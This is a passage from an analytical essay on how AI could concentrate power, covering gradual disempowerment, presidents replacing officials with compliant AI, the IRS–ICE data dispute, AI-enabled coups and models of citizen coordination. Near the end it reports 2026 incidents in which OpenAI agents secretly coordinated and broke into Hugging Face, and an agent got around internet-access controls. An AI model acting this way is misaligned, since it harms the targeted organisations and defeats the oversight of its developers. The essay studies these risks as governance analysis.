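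Davidson doesn't expect AI systems to take the owners' place. Even if AI systems earned wages, competition among them could push their pay down to the cost of the computing they run on, leaving them nothing to save. People could also keep up with the economy by having AI invest for them. He thinks the few leaders of the main states and companies could agree to limit their competition because they deal with one another repeatedly. He also thinks handing decisions to a well-aligned AI might increase people's effective control, since people are often incompetent and selfish.

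To keep everyone else from depending on yearly state payments, he suggests that the state give them money from AI taxes and require them to invest it and live only on the returns.

Defenders of the disempowerment hypothesis, some of whom wrote the original paper, replied beneath Davidson's notes. Some of their replies still describe outcomes in which power is concentrated. One was that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. Anthropic's share sale would change that for one company, but buyers would get a claim on its profits and very little say in what it does. Another was that a person who loses their savings today can still work, whereas someone who lives entirely on investments may have nothing left if the state stops protecting them. Both replies explain why most people might lose power, which Davidson already accepts.

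The defenders' best reply is that the person nominally in charge of a state or company is often closer to a servant of the institution, and that its AI systems will serve the institution's interests ahead of that person's. Davidson assumes instead that the people with formal control really do have control. In Britain, officials still collect taxes in the king's name, but he no longer has much say over the taxes or how the government spends them. A president whose government ran on AI could similarly end up signing decisions that the system had in effect already made. If the systems obeyed the president personally, the country would be moving towards a dictatorship, which citizens and other parts of the state would resist.

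The British example is weaker than it looks. Another commenter pointed out that kings didn't lose their power smoothly or unnoticed. Charles I was executed after fighting Parliament, and James II lost his throne. Davidson also asked why leaders who saw their AI systems becoming more loyal to the institution than to them wouldn't simply change the systems' instructions.

Leaders might see the problem and still prefer not to act. A defender imagined a leader who accepts a hundred years of wealth and power in exchange for letting an AI do as it pleases with the estate afterwards. Other leaders would then have to make similar bargains to keep up. Leaders who wanted to cooperate to stop this would also have to agree on how to divide the benefits, and no division is obviously fair.

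Anthropic offers some evidence for each side. Its founders will have about as much formal control as anyone could have over a public company, yet they told investors that the business would lose to its rivals without AI that helps to build AI. This resembles the defenders' description of people who are in charge but don't feel free to change course. However, two rival chief executives quickly made the same promise about outside evaluators, as Davidson's argument would predict, though using evaluators requires much less sacrifice than slowing down. If the leading developers agreed to give up revenue or a competitive lead, and kept to the agreement for years, that would be much better evidence that the people in charge can still change course.

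## When an elected executive uses AI to gain power

An elected executive already has power over other people, which a company has to ask officials for. He is limited partly because he needs officials, soldiers and government lawyers to carry out his orders, and they can refuse an order, delay it or tell a journalist about it. If AI systems did their work, he would need far fewer of them. The aggrandizement model applies directly here, because a leader chooses to weaken a check and gains power from doing so.

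O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026), in *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, explain why people sometimes resist a president. American officials have some legal protection if they refuse to break the law, and a later administration may prosecute them if they break it. They also have moral and political views. None of this applies to an AI system by default. Human whistleblowers exposed the abuses at Abu Ghraib, but a government would build its AI systems to keep secrets. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter don't oppose AI in government, and they accept that it has not yet transformed the executive branch.

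### An order that needs 400 auditors

Suppose a president wants the tax agency to audit 20,000 people who gave money to the opposition. If each auditor handles 50 cases, he needs 400 auditors. If each has a 1 percent chance of telling a journalist, independently of the others, the chance that nobody does is about 2 percent. If an AI system picks the cases and writes the letters and justifications, ten people might be enough, and the chance that nobody talks rises to about 90 percent. The president can also choose ten people he trusts, which is hard with 400. The audits would still be difficult to hide, since 20,000 people would receive letters and some would compare them, but it would be easier to hide who ordered the audits and why.

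Automation can also make one person's refusal more effective, but only until the president finds a substitute. If 40 of the 400 auditors refuse, the other 360 can still do 18,000 audits, so scattered refusals slow the order without stopping it. In a team of ten, a single engineer who refuses might stop everything, but the president can replace one engineer much faster than 40 auditors.

*AI Governance under Political Turnover* (Peterson, 2026) describes a similar case involving official review. Before a government can rely on AI for legal decisions, it needs stable criteria and records to show that the decisions follow the law. A later leader's staff can study those criteria and revise a justification until it passes review. Human reviewers read the same rule differently, so a wording that satisfies one may fail with the next, but staff who find a wording that passes a single automated reviewer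 can use it 20,000 times.

### Tax records and deportation

A real dispute of this kind occurred in the United States in 2025. It involved ordinary matching software and, as far as the reporting shows, no AI. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which carries out deportations, wanted home addresses from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency. Tax records are confidential, and an official who unlawfully discloses them can be imprisoned for up to five years.

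According to ProPublica, the IRS's acting general counsel refused to share the data. The administration replaced that lawyer with Andrew De Mello, whom it considered more willing to carry out the president's agenda. In June, De Mello also refused, because ICE had asked for 7.3 million addresses without the required assurance that each person was under criminal investigation. He lost his job two days later. Several other lawyers and engineers avoided the project because they feared prosecution. The White House said the plan was lawful and part of the mass deportations Trump had promised voters.

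Meanwhile, IRS engineers were building a program to match ICE's lists to tax files automatically. Former officials told ProPublica that earlier requests from law enforcement rarely covered more than a dozen people, and that agencies had to explain why the information mattered to a criminal inquiry. ICE requested 1.28 million addresses that summer, which would have taken more than 100,000 requests at a dozen names each. ICE named the same contact person for all 1.28 million, according to MundoNow's *Federal Appeals Court Blocks IRS Data Sharing With ICE* (2026).

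The IRS gave immigration authorities 47,289 addresses before a district judge blocked the sharing in November 2025. In February 2026, an appeals court panel sided with the government in a related case, holding that the IRS may give addresses to criminal investigators who make a valid request, according to FedScoop's *Appeals court gives OK to IRS to keep sharing information with ICE*. In September 2026, another panel of the same court upheld the block, objecting that the IRS's automated procedure did not make sure the requests were valid. The Straits Times' *IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court rules* reported that the procedure accepted any five- or nine-digit number in the address field, even if it wasn't a real postal code.

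The dispute supports much of the argument about officials. The first lawyer's replacement also refused, and the program then removed most of the individual review that had made refusal possible. But the courts still worked as a check, and the government shared far fewer than the 7.3 million addresses ICE had wanted.

There is less evidence of AI itself playing this part. Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, reports that the Department of Government Efficiency used Llama 2, a language model from Meta, to sort federal employees' replies to an email offering them deferred resignation. It also used AI to assess whether the work they described was essential. He warns that the same tools could be used to look for disloyalty, and Meta could not prevent this because anyone can run the model without its permission. He doesn't claim that the government has used them that way.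 By April 2026 the government's inventory listed 3,611 uses of AI, about half of them in operation or on trial, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable*. This is evidence of rapid adoption, but most of those uses may be harmless.

### Trump's focus on his own branch

Whether a leader would want to use AI to gain power depends partly on which checks limit his power. *U.S. Democratic Backsliding in Comparative Perspective* (Carrier and Carothers, 2025) compares Trump's first seven months back in office with backsliding in Brazil, Ecuador, El Salvador, Hungary, India, Poland and Turkey. It concludes that he was pursuing executive aggrandizement and put unusual effort into dominating the executive branch itself. He dismissed seventeen inspectors general, who investigate misconduct inside agencies, and made it easier to fire civil servants.

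Leaders in other countries also put loyalists into government jobs, but usually as a secondary aim. Most faced fewer limits from inside the executive branch, so they could target courts and legislatures first. American presidents find courts and legislatures much harder to restructure, and they face more rules within their own branch.

Trump therefore concentrated on the check that automation could weaken most directly. Rozenshtein, who once worked in the Justice Department, argues that the real limit on presidential control has always been practical, because nobody can supervise nearly three million employees. A model trained on a president's speeches and orders could compare every memo with his preferences and infer what he would want on subjects he had never considered.

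Carrier and Carothers also found that Trump moved faster than most of the other leaders. In Hungary, comparable steps to control the executive workforce took about a year. But the damage in the United States was less severe than in most of the other countries, because Trump had not written his changes into the constitution or widely used force or prosecution against opponents.

The comparison ends in August 2025 and doesn't measure what AI contributed. Nearly everything it describes is a dismissal, an executive order or a threat to funding. It is good evidence that an aggrandizer may want an obedient executive branch, but it doesn't show whether AI would give him one.

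### Six systems in six countries

In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) traced six deployed AI systems through ten stages, from the original idea and its public justification to testing, oversight and current use. At each stage they looked for features that support six authoritarian practices: expanding the capacity for coercion, eroding accountability, keeping safeguards that are only symbolic, controlling information, repressing people before they act, and excluding particular groups.

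| System | Place | Use | What happened to oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flock Safety cameras | United States | Reading licence plates | Police must log a reason for each search, but often write something too vague to audit |
| Facial recognition vans | United Kingdom | Finding suspects | Operators have wide discretion over what counts as proportionate use |
| SlimmeCheck | Amsterdam | Detecting welfare fraud | Tests found bias, and the city dropped the system |
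| Lavender | Gaza | Recommending military targets | Israel's military says analysts verify targets; investigators reported checks of about 20 seconds |
| Integrated Joint Operations Platform | Xinjiang | Policing | Little is public about oversight or safeguards |
| Sfera | Moscow | Metro payments by face | Russian law exempts police and security services from its limits on biometric data |

Sania and colleagues expected the features to differ between democracies and autocracies, but found no clear division. Officials in both kinds of state linked large databases and left gaps in the rules. Moscow introduced Sfera as a quicker way to pay fares, but by 2022 police had used it to detain 141 people for taking part in protests. Police also arrested some past protesters before public holidays, when no protest had begun.

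The Xinjiang platform used advanced image recognition to collect data, but fairly simple rules to decide whom to detain. A government therefore doesn't need very capable AI for repression, although it would need much more capable AI to replace most of its officials.

The six cases can't show how often government AI leads to such practices. Sania and colleagues chose systems for surveillance, predictive policing or information control, relied on public sources in English, and left the study of features that protect against abuse for later work. SlimmeCheck is an exception in their sample. Amsterdam published the results of its trial, and officials could justify ending the trial because the system performed worse than the method it was meant to replace.

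### The defence of automation

The discretion that lets officials refuse unlawful orders also lets them obstruct lawful ones and treat similar people differently out of prejudice or fatigue. Rozenshtein expects AI to bring faster service, better compliance and less bias, and he wants governments to use it. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) treats AI as an extension of how bureaucracy already limits individual discretion so that decisions follow known rules. On this view, a well-designed system could make a government easier to understand and hold responsible.

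It could also be easier to audit. In the IRS case, the district judge found that the agency had broken the law about 42,695 times, according to Law&Crime's *IRS violated internal rules over 42,000 times by giving ICE taxpayer information*. She could give a number because the agency had used one matching procedure and had records of what ICE supplied. If 400 officials had each decided for themselves, a court would have had to work out each one's reasons. A single order could also halt the whole procedure.

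But the audit came after ICE had the addresses. FedScoop's *Appeals court keeps block on IRS from sharing taxpayer data with ICE* reported that the appeals court thought such disclosures would be difficult or impossible to remedy. A record helps most when a court can prevent the harm or undo it.

Uniform enforcement can also make a law harsher without any vote in the legislature. If the fine for a minor offence is $1,000 and officials catch one offence in fifty, the average fine per offence is $20. A system that catches every offence raises that average to $1,000. Rozenshtein points out that Congress set many penalties on the assumption that prosecutors would ignore minor violations. A president could exploit this by fully enforcing every rule in areas where his opponents are likely to break the rules.

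Peterson uses a formal model to identify a further problem with relying on audits. In the model, a government decides how far to automate and standardise its procedures before it knows who will win the next election. Standardised checks make open violations easy to catch, which helps under any successor. Once they have deterred open violations, the remaining danger is abuse designed to pass the checks, which further standardisation can make easier. Peterson suggests keeping audits but limiting how freely insiders can test the review system, so that a later government finds it harder to learn what will pass. This result is theoretical and would matter less if courts judged an action by its purpose as well as its paperwork.

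### Taking power with very few supporters

In the extreme, the same substitution could make a coup possible. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could let a small group, or even one person, seize power.

1. People who seize or hold power have so far needed many others to cooperate, including soldiers and officials.
2. Advanced AI could do the work of those people.
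3. A small group could control the most capable systems, or make them loyal to itself.

The first premise has considerable historical support. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) applies it to dictators, who need supporters to administer the state and prevent uprisings but would no longer need them if obedient AI performed the state's main functions. The second premise is a forecast, since a system that sorts emails is far less capable than one that can run a ministry or hold a capital city.

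The third premise depends on choices that governments and developers have not yet made. O'Keefe and his co-authors ask whether engineers could build government AI that automatically complies with court orders or reports abuses to Congress. Such a system would restore some of the resistance that human officials provide, as long as the president couldn't remove those features or buy a system without them.

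A coup of this kind would not be executive aggrandizement in Bermeo's sense, because nobody would approve it by vote or lawful decree. But a coup would be much easier for an executive who had already lawfully automated the army and civil service.

### How the two processes could join

Gradual disempowerment would make aggrandizement easier. If a government no longer depends on its citizens' taxes and labour, people who resist its leader are less likely to succeed. In Grillo and colleagues' model, a court that loses 3 units by resisting, and has a 40 percent chance of success, resists any reform that would harm it by more than 7.5 units. If automation cuts that chance to 10 percent, the court resists only reforms that would harm it by more than 30 units, so the leader can take steps four times as large without provoking resistance.

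An aggrandizer can speed up automation in return. He can order agencies to adopt AI, dismiss the workers it replaces, and exempt the new systems from review. He also has reasons to keep some workers, because government jobs reward supporters. Ecuador's Correa doubled the number of ministries in his cabinet over ten years, according to Carrier and Carothers. A leader who relies on patronage might automate the work of police and tax inspectors, whose refusal to obey could hurt him, and keep the jobs he gives to allies.

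If automation came first, governments of every party would buy AI for routine work, mostly to save money. Staff numbers would fall while ratings of courts and elections hardly changed. Then an aggrandizer would win office and inherit the systems. He could quickly turn them against his opponents, with few resignations or leaks, because most of the people who might have objected would already have left. An observer waiting for officials to protest could miss the change.

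If the aggrandizer came before most of the automation, the conflict would too. Officials would refuse orders, and he would replace them and then automate the work they had refused to do, even where the software saved little money or made many mistakes. The IRS dispute followed this sequence. Most of the other uses in the federal inventory probably have more to do with cost and convenience, so both sequences could be under way in the same government.

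The clearest difference would be in which jobs governments automate first. A government trying to save money would tend to start with expensive, repetitive tasks, while an executive seeking power would be more interested in tasks that officials might refuse to do. In a tax agency, some tasks fit both descriptions, so an observer would need to check whether work that officials had objected to was automated before equally costly work that nobody had objected to.

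In either order, voting the leader out would not bring back the 400 auditors, and his successor might want to keep a system that obeys her. Peterson's model also implies that a temporary push to modernise can leave later democratic governments with procedures that are hard to reverse.

The leader might lose control too. *The Chancellor Trap* (2026) describes an automated system that raised debts against welfare recipients on the presumption that they owed the money. Recipients found it almost impossible to challenge the notices, and ministers remained insulated from the harm until its scale forced a public inquiry. A leader who replaces his officials with AI removes people who might refuse him, but also people who might tell him that a policy is failing. His judgement could then matter as little as everyone else's. An observer could test for this by checking whether the government still changed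 course when he changed his mind.

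## How citizens coordinate against a visible violation

Citizens can restrain an executive even after he has replaced the officials who might have refused his orders. But a citizen who protests alone achieves nothing and may suffer for it, so people want to know whether others will join them. A violation that everyone can see helps them judge whether others will.

*The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast, 1997) models the defence of rights as a coordination problem among citizens. A ruler who violates their rights stays in power if they acquiesce, but loses office if enough of them resist together. If he expects them to resist, he does better to respect the limits on his power, so nobody outside the country has to enforce those limits.

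### Two groups and one ruler

Suppose that a ruler's violation costs each of two groups 3. Resisting costs a group 1, and it stops the violation only if both groups resist. The results for one group are:

| | The other group resists | The other group does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| This group resists | −1 | −4 |
| This group does nothing | −3 | −3 |

If *p* is the chance that the other group will resist, a group's expected payoff from resisting is −1 × *p* − 4 × (1 − *p*), or −4 + 3*p*. Its payoff from doing nothing is −3. Resisting is therefore better whenever *p* is above 1/3, which is the loss from resisting (1) divided by the loss it could prevent (3).

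This leaves two stable outcomes. If each group expects the other to resist, both resist and the ruler fails. If each expects the other to stay home, both stay home, although both would have preferred to resist together. Suppose each group thinks there is a 50% chance that the other noticed the ruler's action and, if it did, a 50% chance that it considers the action a violation. Each group then sees only a 25% chance of help, so neither acts, even if both are outraged.

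Mittal and Weingast argue in *Constitutional Stability and the Deferential Court* that citizens usually disagree about rights and procedures, which makes spontaneous coordination nearly impossible. A constitution can help by providing focal points, rules that people use to judge a ruler because they expect others to use the same ones. In *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, Hadfield and Weingast (2014) extend the idea to law in general. People punish an offender together only if they share a scheme for deciding what is punishable, which is easier when the scheme is clear, stable, open and universal.

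The ruler can also divide the groups by taking from only one of them. The spared group has no loss of its own to prevent now, so it will give up 1 to help only if it thinks this will earn it help later, when the ruler turns on it. If that later help would prevent a loss of 3, the group must think the chance of earning it is above 1/3. If the ruler also gives the group 1 of what he took, which it would lose by helping, it must think the chance is above 2/3.

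### Ten small steps

Now suppose the same ruler takes steps that each lower each group's payoff by 0.5. Resisting still lowers a group's payoff by 1, so no single step is worth resisting, even for a group certain the other will help. Ten steps lower each group's payoff by 5, far more than the violation that both would have resisted.

The groups could avoid this if they considered the nine steps that will follow when deciding whether to resist the first. The next table assumes that successful resistance stops all the remaining steps but doesn't undo the earlier ones.

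| Steps still to come | Loss that resistance would prevent | Chance of the other's help that makes it worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | Above 20% |
| 6 | 3 | Above 33% |
| 4 | 2 | Above 50% |
| 3 | 1.5 | Above 67% |
| 2 | 1 | None |

The best time to resist is therefore at the start, when the groups have the least evidence that a series of changes has begun. Each group must also believe that the other sees a series. Someone who calls for mass protest over a change in how the state appoints judges, because nine worse changes may follow, will sound alarmist to people who see only the one change. By the time the pattern is obvious, there is less left to save, and each group needs to be surer of the other's help before it acts.

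A bright line can solve this problem if both groups treat any breach as worth resisting, however small the immediate harm. Cancelling one local election might do most citizens little harm. They may still resist, because they expect a government that has cancelled one election to cancel others, and expect everyone else to draw the same conclusion.

### What an election date adds

Fearon (2011), in *Self-Enforcing Democracy*, asks where citizens might get a signal they all see at once. In the 2006 working paper's model, a ruler divides a fixed sum between herself and many citizens, who can remove her if enough of them protest. If everyone sees the division, citizens can hold her to a fair bargain. But if each citizen sees only their own share, and small protests go unnoticed, every equilibrium leaves the citizens with nothing.

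If a protest by fewer than a hundred people goes unnoticed, a ruler can cheat ninety-nine people without alerting anyone else. Those ninety-nine can't remove her or bring in the others, so they gain nothing by protesting. Since she can choose any ninety-nine people, nobody can rely on her promises.

Everyone knows when an election is due, so everyone can see if the ruler cancels it and expects others to see it too. When the vote is held, the results combine what individuals have noticed about her performance, which none of them could prove alone. Elections also prevent some needless revolts. Without elections, citizens who can't distinguish a dishonest ruler from bad luck must sometimes rebel after a bad year to keep rulers honest. If they can vote her out instead, they need to rebel only if she refuses to leave.

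Fearon identifies subtle fraud as the weak point in this arrangement. If a ruler bans one opponent, buys a television station and pads the vote in a few districts, citizens receive different signals about whether the election was fair and again struggle to coordinate. Election observers can restore some clarity. Fearon cites Susan Hyde's study of Armenia's 2003 presidential election, which found that in the first round the incumbent received almost 6 percent less on average at polling stations with monitors. Reports by monitoring groups also prompted the mass protests in Ukraine in the winter of 2004–05. But observer groups that reach different verdicts can add to the confusion.

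An aggrandizer has to win, rig or cancel the next election, but under gradual disempowerment, a government that ran mostly on AI could hold the election on time and count the votes honestly. Citizens who relied on Fearon's signal would conclude that nothing was wrong, even if the winner had little influence over the government.

### Why aggrandizers avoid bright lines

Fearon's account predicts that a careful aggrandizer will avoid actions that give a clear signal. Ingham (2025), in *Institutional Forbearance as a Mechanism of Democratic Stability*, argues that the aggrandizer has a further reason to seek out actions of uncertain legitimacy. Ingham defines these as actions that comply with democracy's rules, although some citizens don't know that they comply or don't expect others to accept them.

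One of his examples comes from 2016, when Republican senators refused to hold hearings on Merrick Garland, President Obama's Supreme Court nominee. No written rule required hearings. Senate Democrats had earlier blocked many of President Bush's lower-court nominees, so people could sincerely disagree about whether an unwritten rule still existed. Some citizens thought the refusal was an abuse and others accepted it.

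In Ingham's theory, the damage comes from how each side interprets the other's reaction. People who think the act is a violation see millions accept it, while people who think it is legitimate see millions object. Each side concludes that the other cares more about its party than about the rules, and so expects less help from it when a real violation occurs. For example, if such a dispute lowered each group's estimate of the chance that the other would help from 40 percent to 30 percent, the two groups in the game would no longer resist the violation worth 3.

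Higher-order doubt can have the same effect even when everyone recognises a violation, because people may wonder whether others have noticed it, or whether others think they have. Ingham suggests this as one explanation for why democracies often decline gradually.

The lack of a bright line therefore separates gradual disempowerment from executive aggrandizement only by degree. An aggrandizer's steps come close to existing limits, such as the independence of judges, and he may eventually have to cross one. A ministry that automates its correspondence isn't near any limit that citizens recognise.

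Ingham's theory also implies that treating every ambiguous step as a violation is risky, because citizens can resist legitimate acts by mistake. Many of the people who stormed the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 believed false claims that the election had been stolen, and the theory would predict that people who believed this would revolt. A campaign that called every use of AI in government a seizure of power could make its opponents less willing to join it when something worse happened.

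### Whether voters punish a clear violation

Weingast's model assumes that the victims of a violation want to resist it if others will. In *Democracy in America?*, Graham and Svolik (2020) tested how far that holds when the violation benefits a voter's own party. They asked a nationally representative sample of Americans to choose between pairs of hypothetical candidates with different parties, policies and personal backgrounds. In some pairs, one candidate also took an undemocratic position, such as ignoring court rulings by the other party's judges or closing polling stations in areas that supported that party. These pairs did not otherwise differ systematically from the control pairs, so any drop in that candidate's support measured how much voters punished the position.

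Candidates lost about 11 percent of the vote when they took an undemocratic position, according to The Monkey Cage's *When Trump stretches democratic norms, do voters care?* (2018). Strong partisans and people with strong policy views punished them less, and the differences grew when the candidates proposed more extreme policies. When Graham and Svolik compared only candidates with the combinations of party and policy usual in real elections, the penalty fell to 3.5 percent. A candidate whose party normally wins 55 percent of the vote would lose with an 11 percent penalty but still win with a 3.5 percent one.

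Graham and Svolik also studied a real violation. On the eve of a 2017 special election in Montana, the Republican candidate, Greg Gianforte, attacked a journalist. About 70 percent of Montanans vote by absentee ballot, according to the Polarization Research Lab, so most had voted before the assault, and Graham and Svolik could compare their votes with those cast afterwards. Gianforte won, but this isn't strong evidence that voters didn't care, because even if one in ten of the remaining voters had deserted him, he would have lost only about 3 percent of the total vote.

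A model by Svolik, reviewed by Grillo and colleagues, explains why polarised voters tolerate more electoral manipulation. Suppose policy runs from −1 to 1, with the incumbent at 1 and the challenger at −1, and a voter's loss is the square of the distance between the winner's policy and the one she prefers. A voter at 1 loses nothing if the incumbent wins and 4 if the challenger does, so she will tolerate manipulation as long as her dislike of it amounts to a loss of less than 4. A voter at 0 loses 1 whoever wins, so she will punish any manipulation. The more voters there are at the extremes, the more manipulation an incumbent can get away with.

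Svolik, Avramovska and colleagues (2023) ran candidate-choice experiments in seven European countries for *In Europe, Democracy Erodes from the Right*. Voters on the illiberal right and people with little interest in politics were the most tolerant of undemocratic candidates. So the two-party system alone does not explain the American result, although in Europe tolerance was concentrated in different groups.

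Suthan Krishnarajan (2023), in *Rationalizing Democracy*, offers a different explanation, based on experiments in the United States and 22 democracies. People who liked a politician's policy tended to see his undemocratic behaviour as democratic, and people who disliked the policy tended to see acceptable behaviour as undemocratic. This is a bigger problem for Weingast's solution than simple partisanship, because voters who knowingly trade democracy for policy at least agree on where the limit is. If voters' politics affects whether they see a violation, even a clearly written limit may fail to coordinate them.

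These experiments can't show whether citizens would protest together, since each respondent chose alone. A field experiment in Hong Kong tested the coordination assumption more directly. For *Are Protests Games of Strategic Complements or Substitutes?*, Davide Cantoni and colleagues asked university students to estimate how many of their peers planned to join the city's annual 1 July march in 2016, then told a random part of the sample the true figure. Students who learned they had underestimated the number became less likely to march, and those who learned they had overestimated it became more likely to.

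This is the opposite of what the two-group game predicts. In the game, both groups are needed, whereas one student among tens of thousands of marchers can stay home and leave the protest to others. The march was also a regular event that nobody expected to bring down a government, and people may behave differently when success depends on a minimum turnout. Still, the result weakens the assumption that people join in as soon as they expect others to.

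Partisan loyalty might be less of an obstacle to resisting gradual disempowerment than to resisting aggrandizement. In Svolik's account, an incumbent can escape punishment because voters who punish him often have to help a party they dislike. Automation doesn't clearly favour one party's voters, and politicians in both American parties have supported limits on AI companies. Partisan loyalty would become a bigger obstacle if one party became closely identified with automation.

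### Steps that break no limit

Most steps towards gradual disempowerment would fail to trigger resistance simply because nobody has done anything wrong. An insurer that automates claims breaks no promise to the public, and a tax office that answers letters faster is doing its job better. Citizens in Weingast's model disagree about where the limit is, but most people would agree that no limit applies to steps like these.

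The benefits also make resistance less likely. Suppose each of the ten steps takes 0.5 in influence from a group, as before, but also gives it 0.3 in cheaper or faster services. The net loss is then 0.2 per step and 2 over all ten. Even a group that foresees the whole series needs to be more than 50 percent sure of the other group's help before it resists the first step, compared with 20 percent without the benefits. A group that gets 0.6 from each step gains more than it loses, so it won't resist.

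The people who lose from AI may be different from the people who benefit. If an insurer replaces 300 claims handlers with AI, they lose their jobs, while hundreds of thousands of customers might pay slightly less. The customers are in the position of the group that Weingast's ruler pays off, although nobody is trying to divide them from the workers. The customers may later lose their own jobs the same way, and by then the claims handlers will be unable to help them by threatening to strike.

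The losses are also private in Fearon's sense. People see the redundancies at their own workplace, but few see the total. National statistics can make the total public, but they combine jobs lost to AI with jobs lost to a recession or to foreign competition, much as citizens in Fearon's model confuse theft with bad luck. Influence is even harder to observe than employment, because a minister who has come to accept every recommendation from an AI system looks much like one who agrees with good advice.

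Many citizens would probably still object at once if, for example, a government let an AI system sentence people to prison without a judge, because they already expect a person to decide such cases. But if a judge stayed and approved sentences drafted by the system, each increase in how often she agreed with it would be too small to protest about. People may also get used to these changes, which would make later ones harder to notice.

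### What the incidents of 2026 set off

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, disclosed that its systems had been attacked a few days earlier. On 20 July, OpenAI found that a large group of its AI agents had probably carried out the attack during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, investigated the agents' conduct in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not approved. About 700 of them joined the attack.

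Few AI transgressions could be clearer than this break-in. Breaking into another company's computers is a crime when a person does it, so nobody needed a new rule to recognise the violation. The victim announced it publicly, and OpenAI acknowledged that its agents were probably responsible.

The response came fairly quickly. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had paused some of the training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. It published a technical report on the attack, and METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published their own. In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation, according to Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission was also investigating AI companies, but Axios reported that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI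 disclosed its role, so it can't count as a reaction to the incident.

On 20 September, an agent in training got around OpenAI's controls on internet access and sent queries to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run, then paused all other training, evaluation and use involving tools for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier cases in which agents had probed US government websites. Reuters reported that OpenAI also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a new model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Another visible incident that year, access to an Australian Medicare portal, raised a similar question about which systems AI may enter.

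These responses to the OpenAI incidents dealt with whether agents stay inside the systems they are given, whether developers notice when they don't, and who should check. None of them concerned the slow replacement of people. A system that did the work of 300 claims handlers and never tried to leave its own network would pass any such check, and the better it did, the more readily other insurers would buy it. The wider calls for a slowdown that autumn might delay replacement as a side effect, but only while the slowdown lasted.

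Separately, a New York State commission was examining AI's effects on the workforce by October 2026, according to WXXI News. This is some evidence that a government can take up a gradual problem without a dramatic event to prompt it. But studying a change is a much weaker response than a company stopping training of its best models within days.

Visible incidents may also influence which limits people agree on. Mittal and Weingast write that too little is known about where focal points come from, but that focal points often emerge in a crisis, through a pact between rival elites. If so, a crisis about hacking will tend to produce rules about hacking. People would need a different kind of crisis, or the ability to agree without one, to settle on a rule about how many decisions officials must still make themselves.

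### Drawing a line on purpose

The most prominent attempt to agree on limits before a catastrophe is the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, presented during the UN General Assembly in September 2025. More than 200 prominent people and more than 70 organisations signed it, asking governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026, with strong enforcement, on which uses and behaviours of AI are too dangerous to allow. Its suggested examples include AI control of nuclear weapons, mass surveillance, systems that pretend to be human, and systems that copy themselves without permission or that people can't shut down.

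Most of these examples name an act, so an observer could in principle tell whether it has happened. This suits them to the kind of coordination Hadfield and Weingast describe. The call also names mass unemployment among the dangers of AI, but none of its examples would forbid any of the steps that lead to it. This is understandable, because no single redundancy causes mass unemployment, and a treaty banning every redundancy due to AI would have almost no supporters.

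Some existing rules require a person to decide. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. This is a clear line because the decision is rare, enormous and easy to identify. Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation covers more ordinary decisions. It gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if these have legal or similarly significant effects on them, with exceptions for contracts, consent and cases that other laws authorise.

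The word "solely" is the difficulty. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German company whose credit scores lenders used, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. This closes part of the gap, because a company can't avoid the rule just by having a person at a bank approve whatever the score implies. But courts will still have to decide how much reliance is too much. The lawyer who signs a thousand AI-drafted rules a year reads every one, spending about three hours on each, so it isn't obvious when her judgement stopped mattering.

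The EU's AI Act instead requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, and it explicitly recognises the danger that people will rely too much on a system's output. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that the start dates for the high-risk duties have moved to December 2027 and August 2028. These duties also apply to one system at a time, so an agency could comply for each of fifty systems and still have nobody who understands how they work together.

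A limit on gradual disempowerment would therefore have to cover a total, which means choosing a number. Like a speed limit, the number doesn't need to mark a natural boundary, as long as everyone knows what it is. For example, a legislature could require every benefits office to keep enough trained staff to decide a tenth of its cases without AI. If an office had 10,000 cases a year and each official could decide 200, it would need five such people, and citizens could see if it had only three.

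Europe's budget rules show how such a number can fail. EU countries agreed to keep their deficits below 3 percent of GDP, which is also an arbitrary limit on something that accumulates gradually. France and Germany broke it early in the 2000s. The figures were public, so everyone could see the breach, but in November 2003 the other governments declined to move towards sanctions. The clear limit made the violation easy to recognise but did not settle who would bear the burden of punishing it. That problem is worse when the violators are powerful and the punishers expect to need the same leniency one day.

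Fearon's work suggests setting a date as well as a number. The law could require each office, on a fixed day each year, to decide 200 randomly chosen cases without AI and publish how long it took and how many decisions survived appeal. If an office refused or failed, everyone would learn of it at once, as they would if a government cancelled an election. An annual test would also reveal a slow decline that no single purchase would show. An office could cheat by keeping a small team solely for the test, so the law would have to require that the officials be chosen at random too.

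Even a good test would measure only one part of people's influence over the result, which is whether they could still do the work. It would also be much easier to apply to courts, tax offices and ministries than to the rest of the economy. A legislature can tell its own agencies to keep skilled staff and pay for them, but a private insurer that had to do so would compete with foreign insurers that did not. In culture, it is hard to imagine what the test would measure. Few people would accept a legal minimum for how much of their reading or conversation must come from other people, even if they thought the amount was becoming too low.

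## How people get used to a slow loss of control

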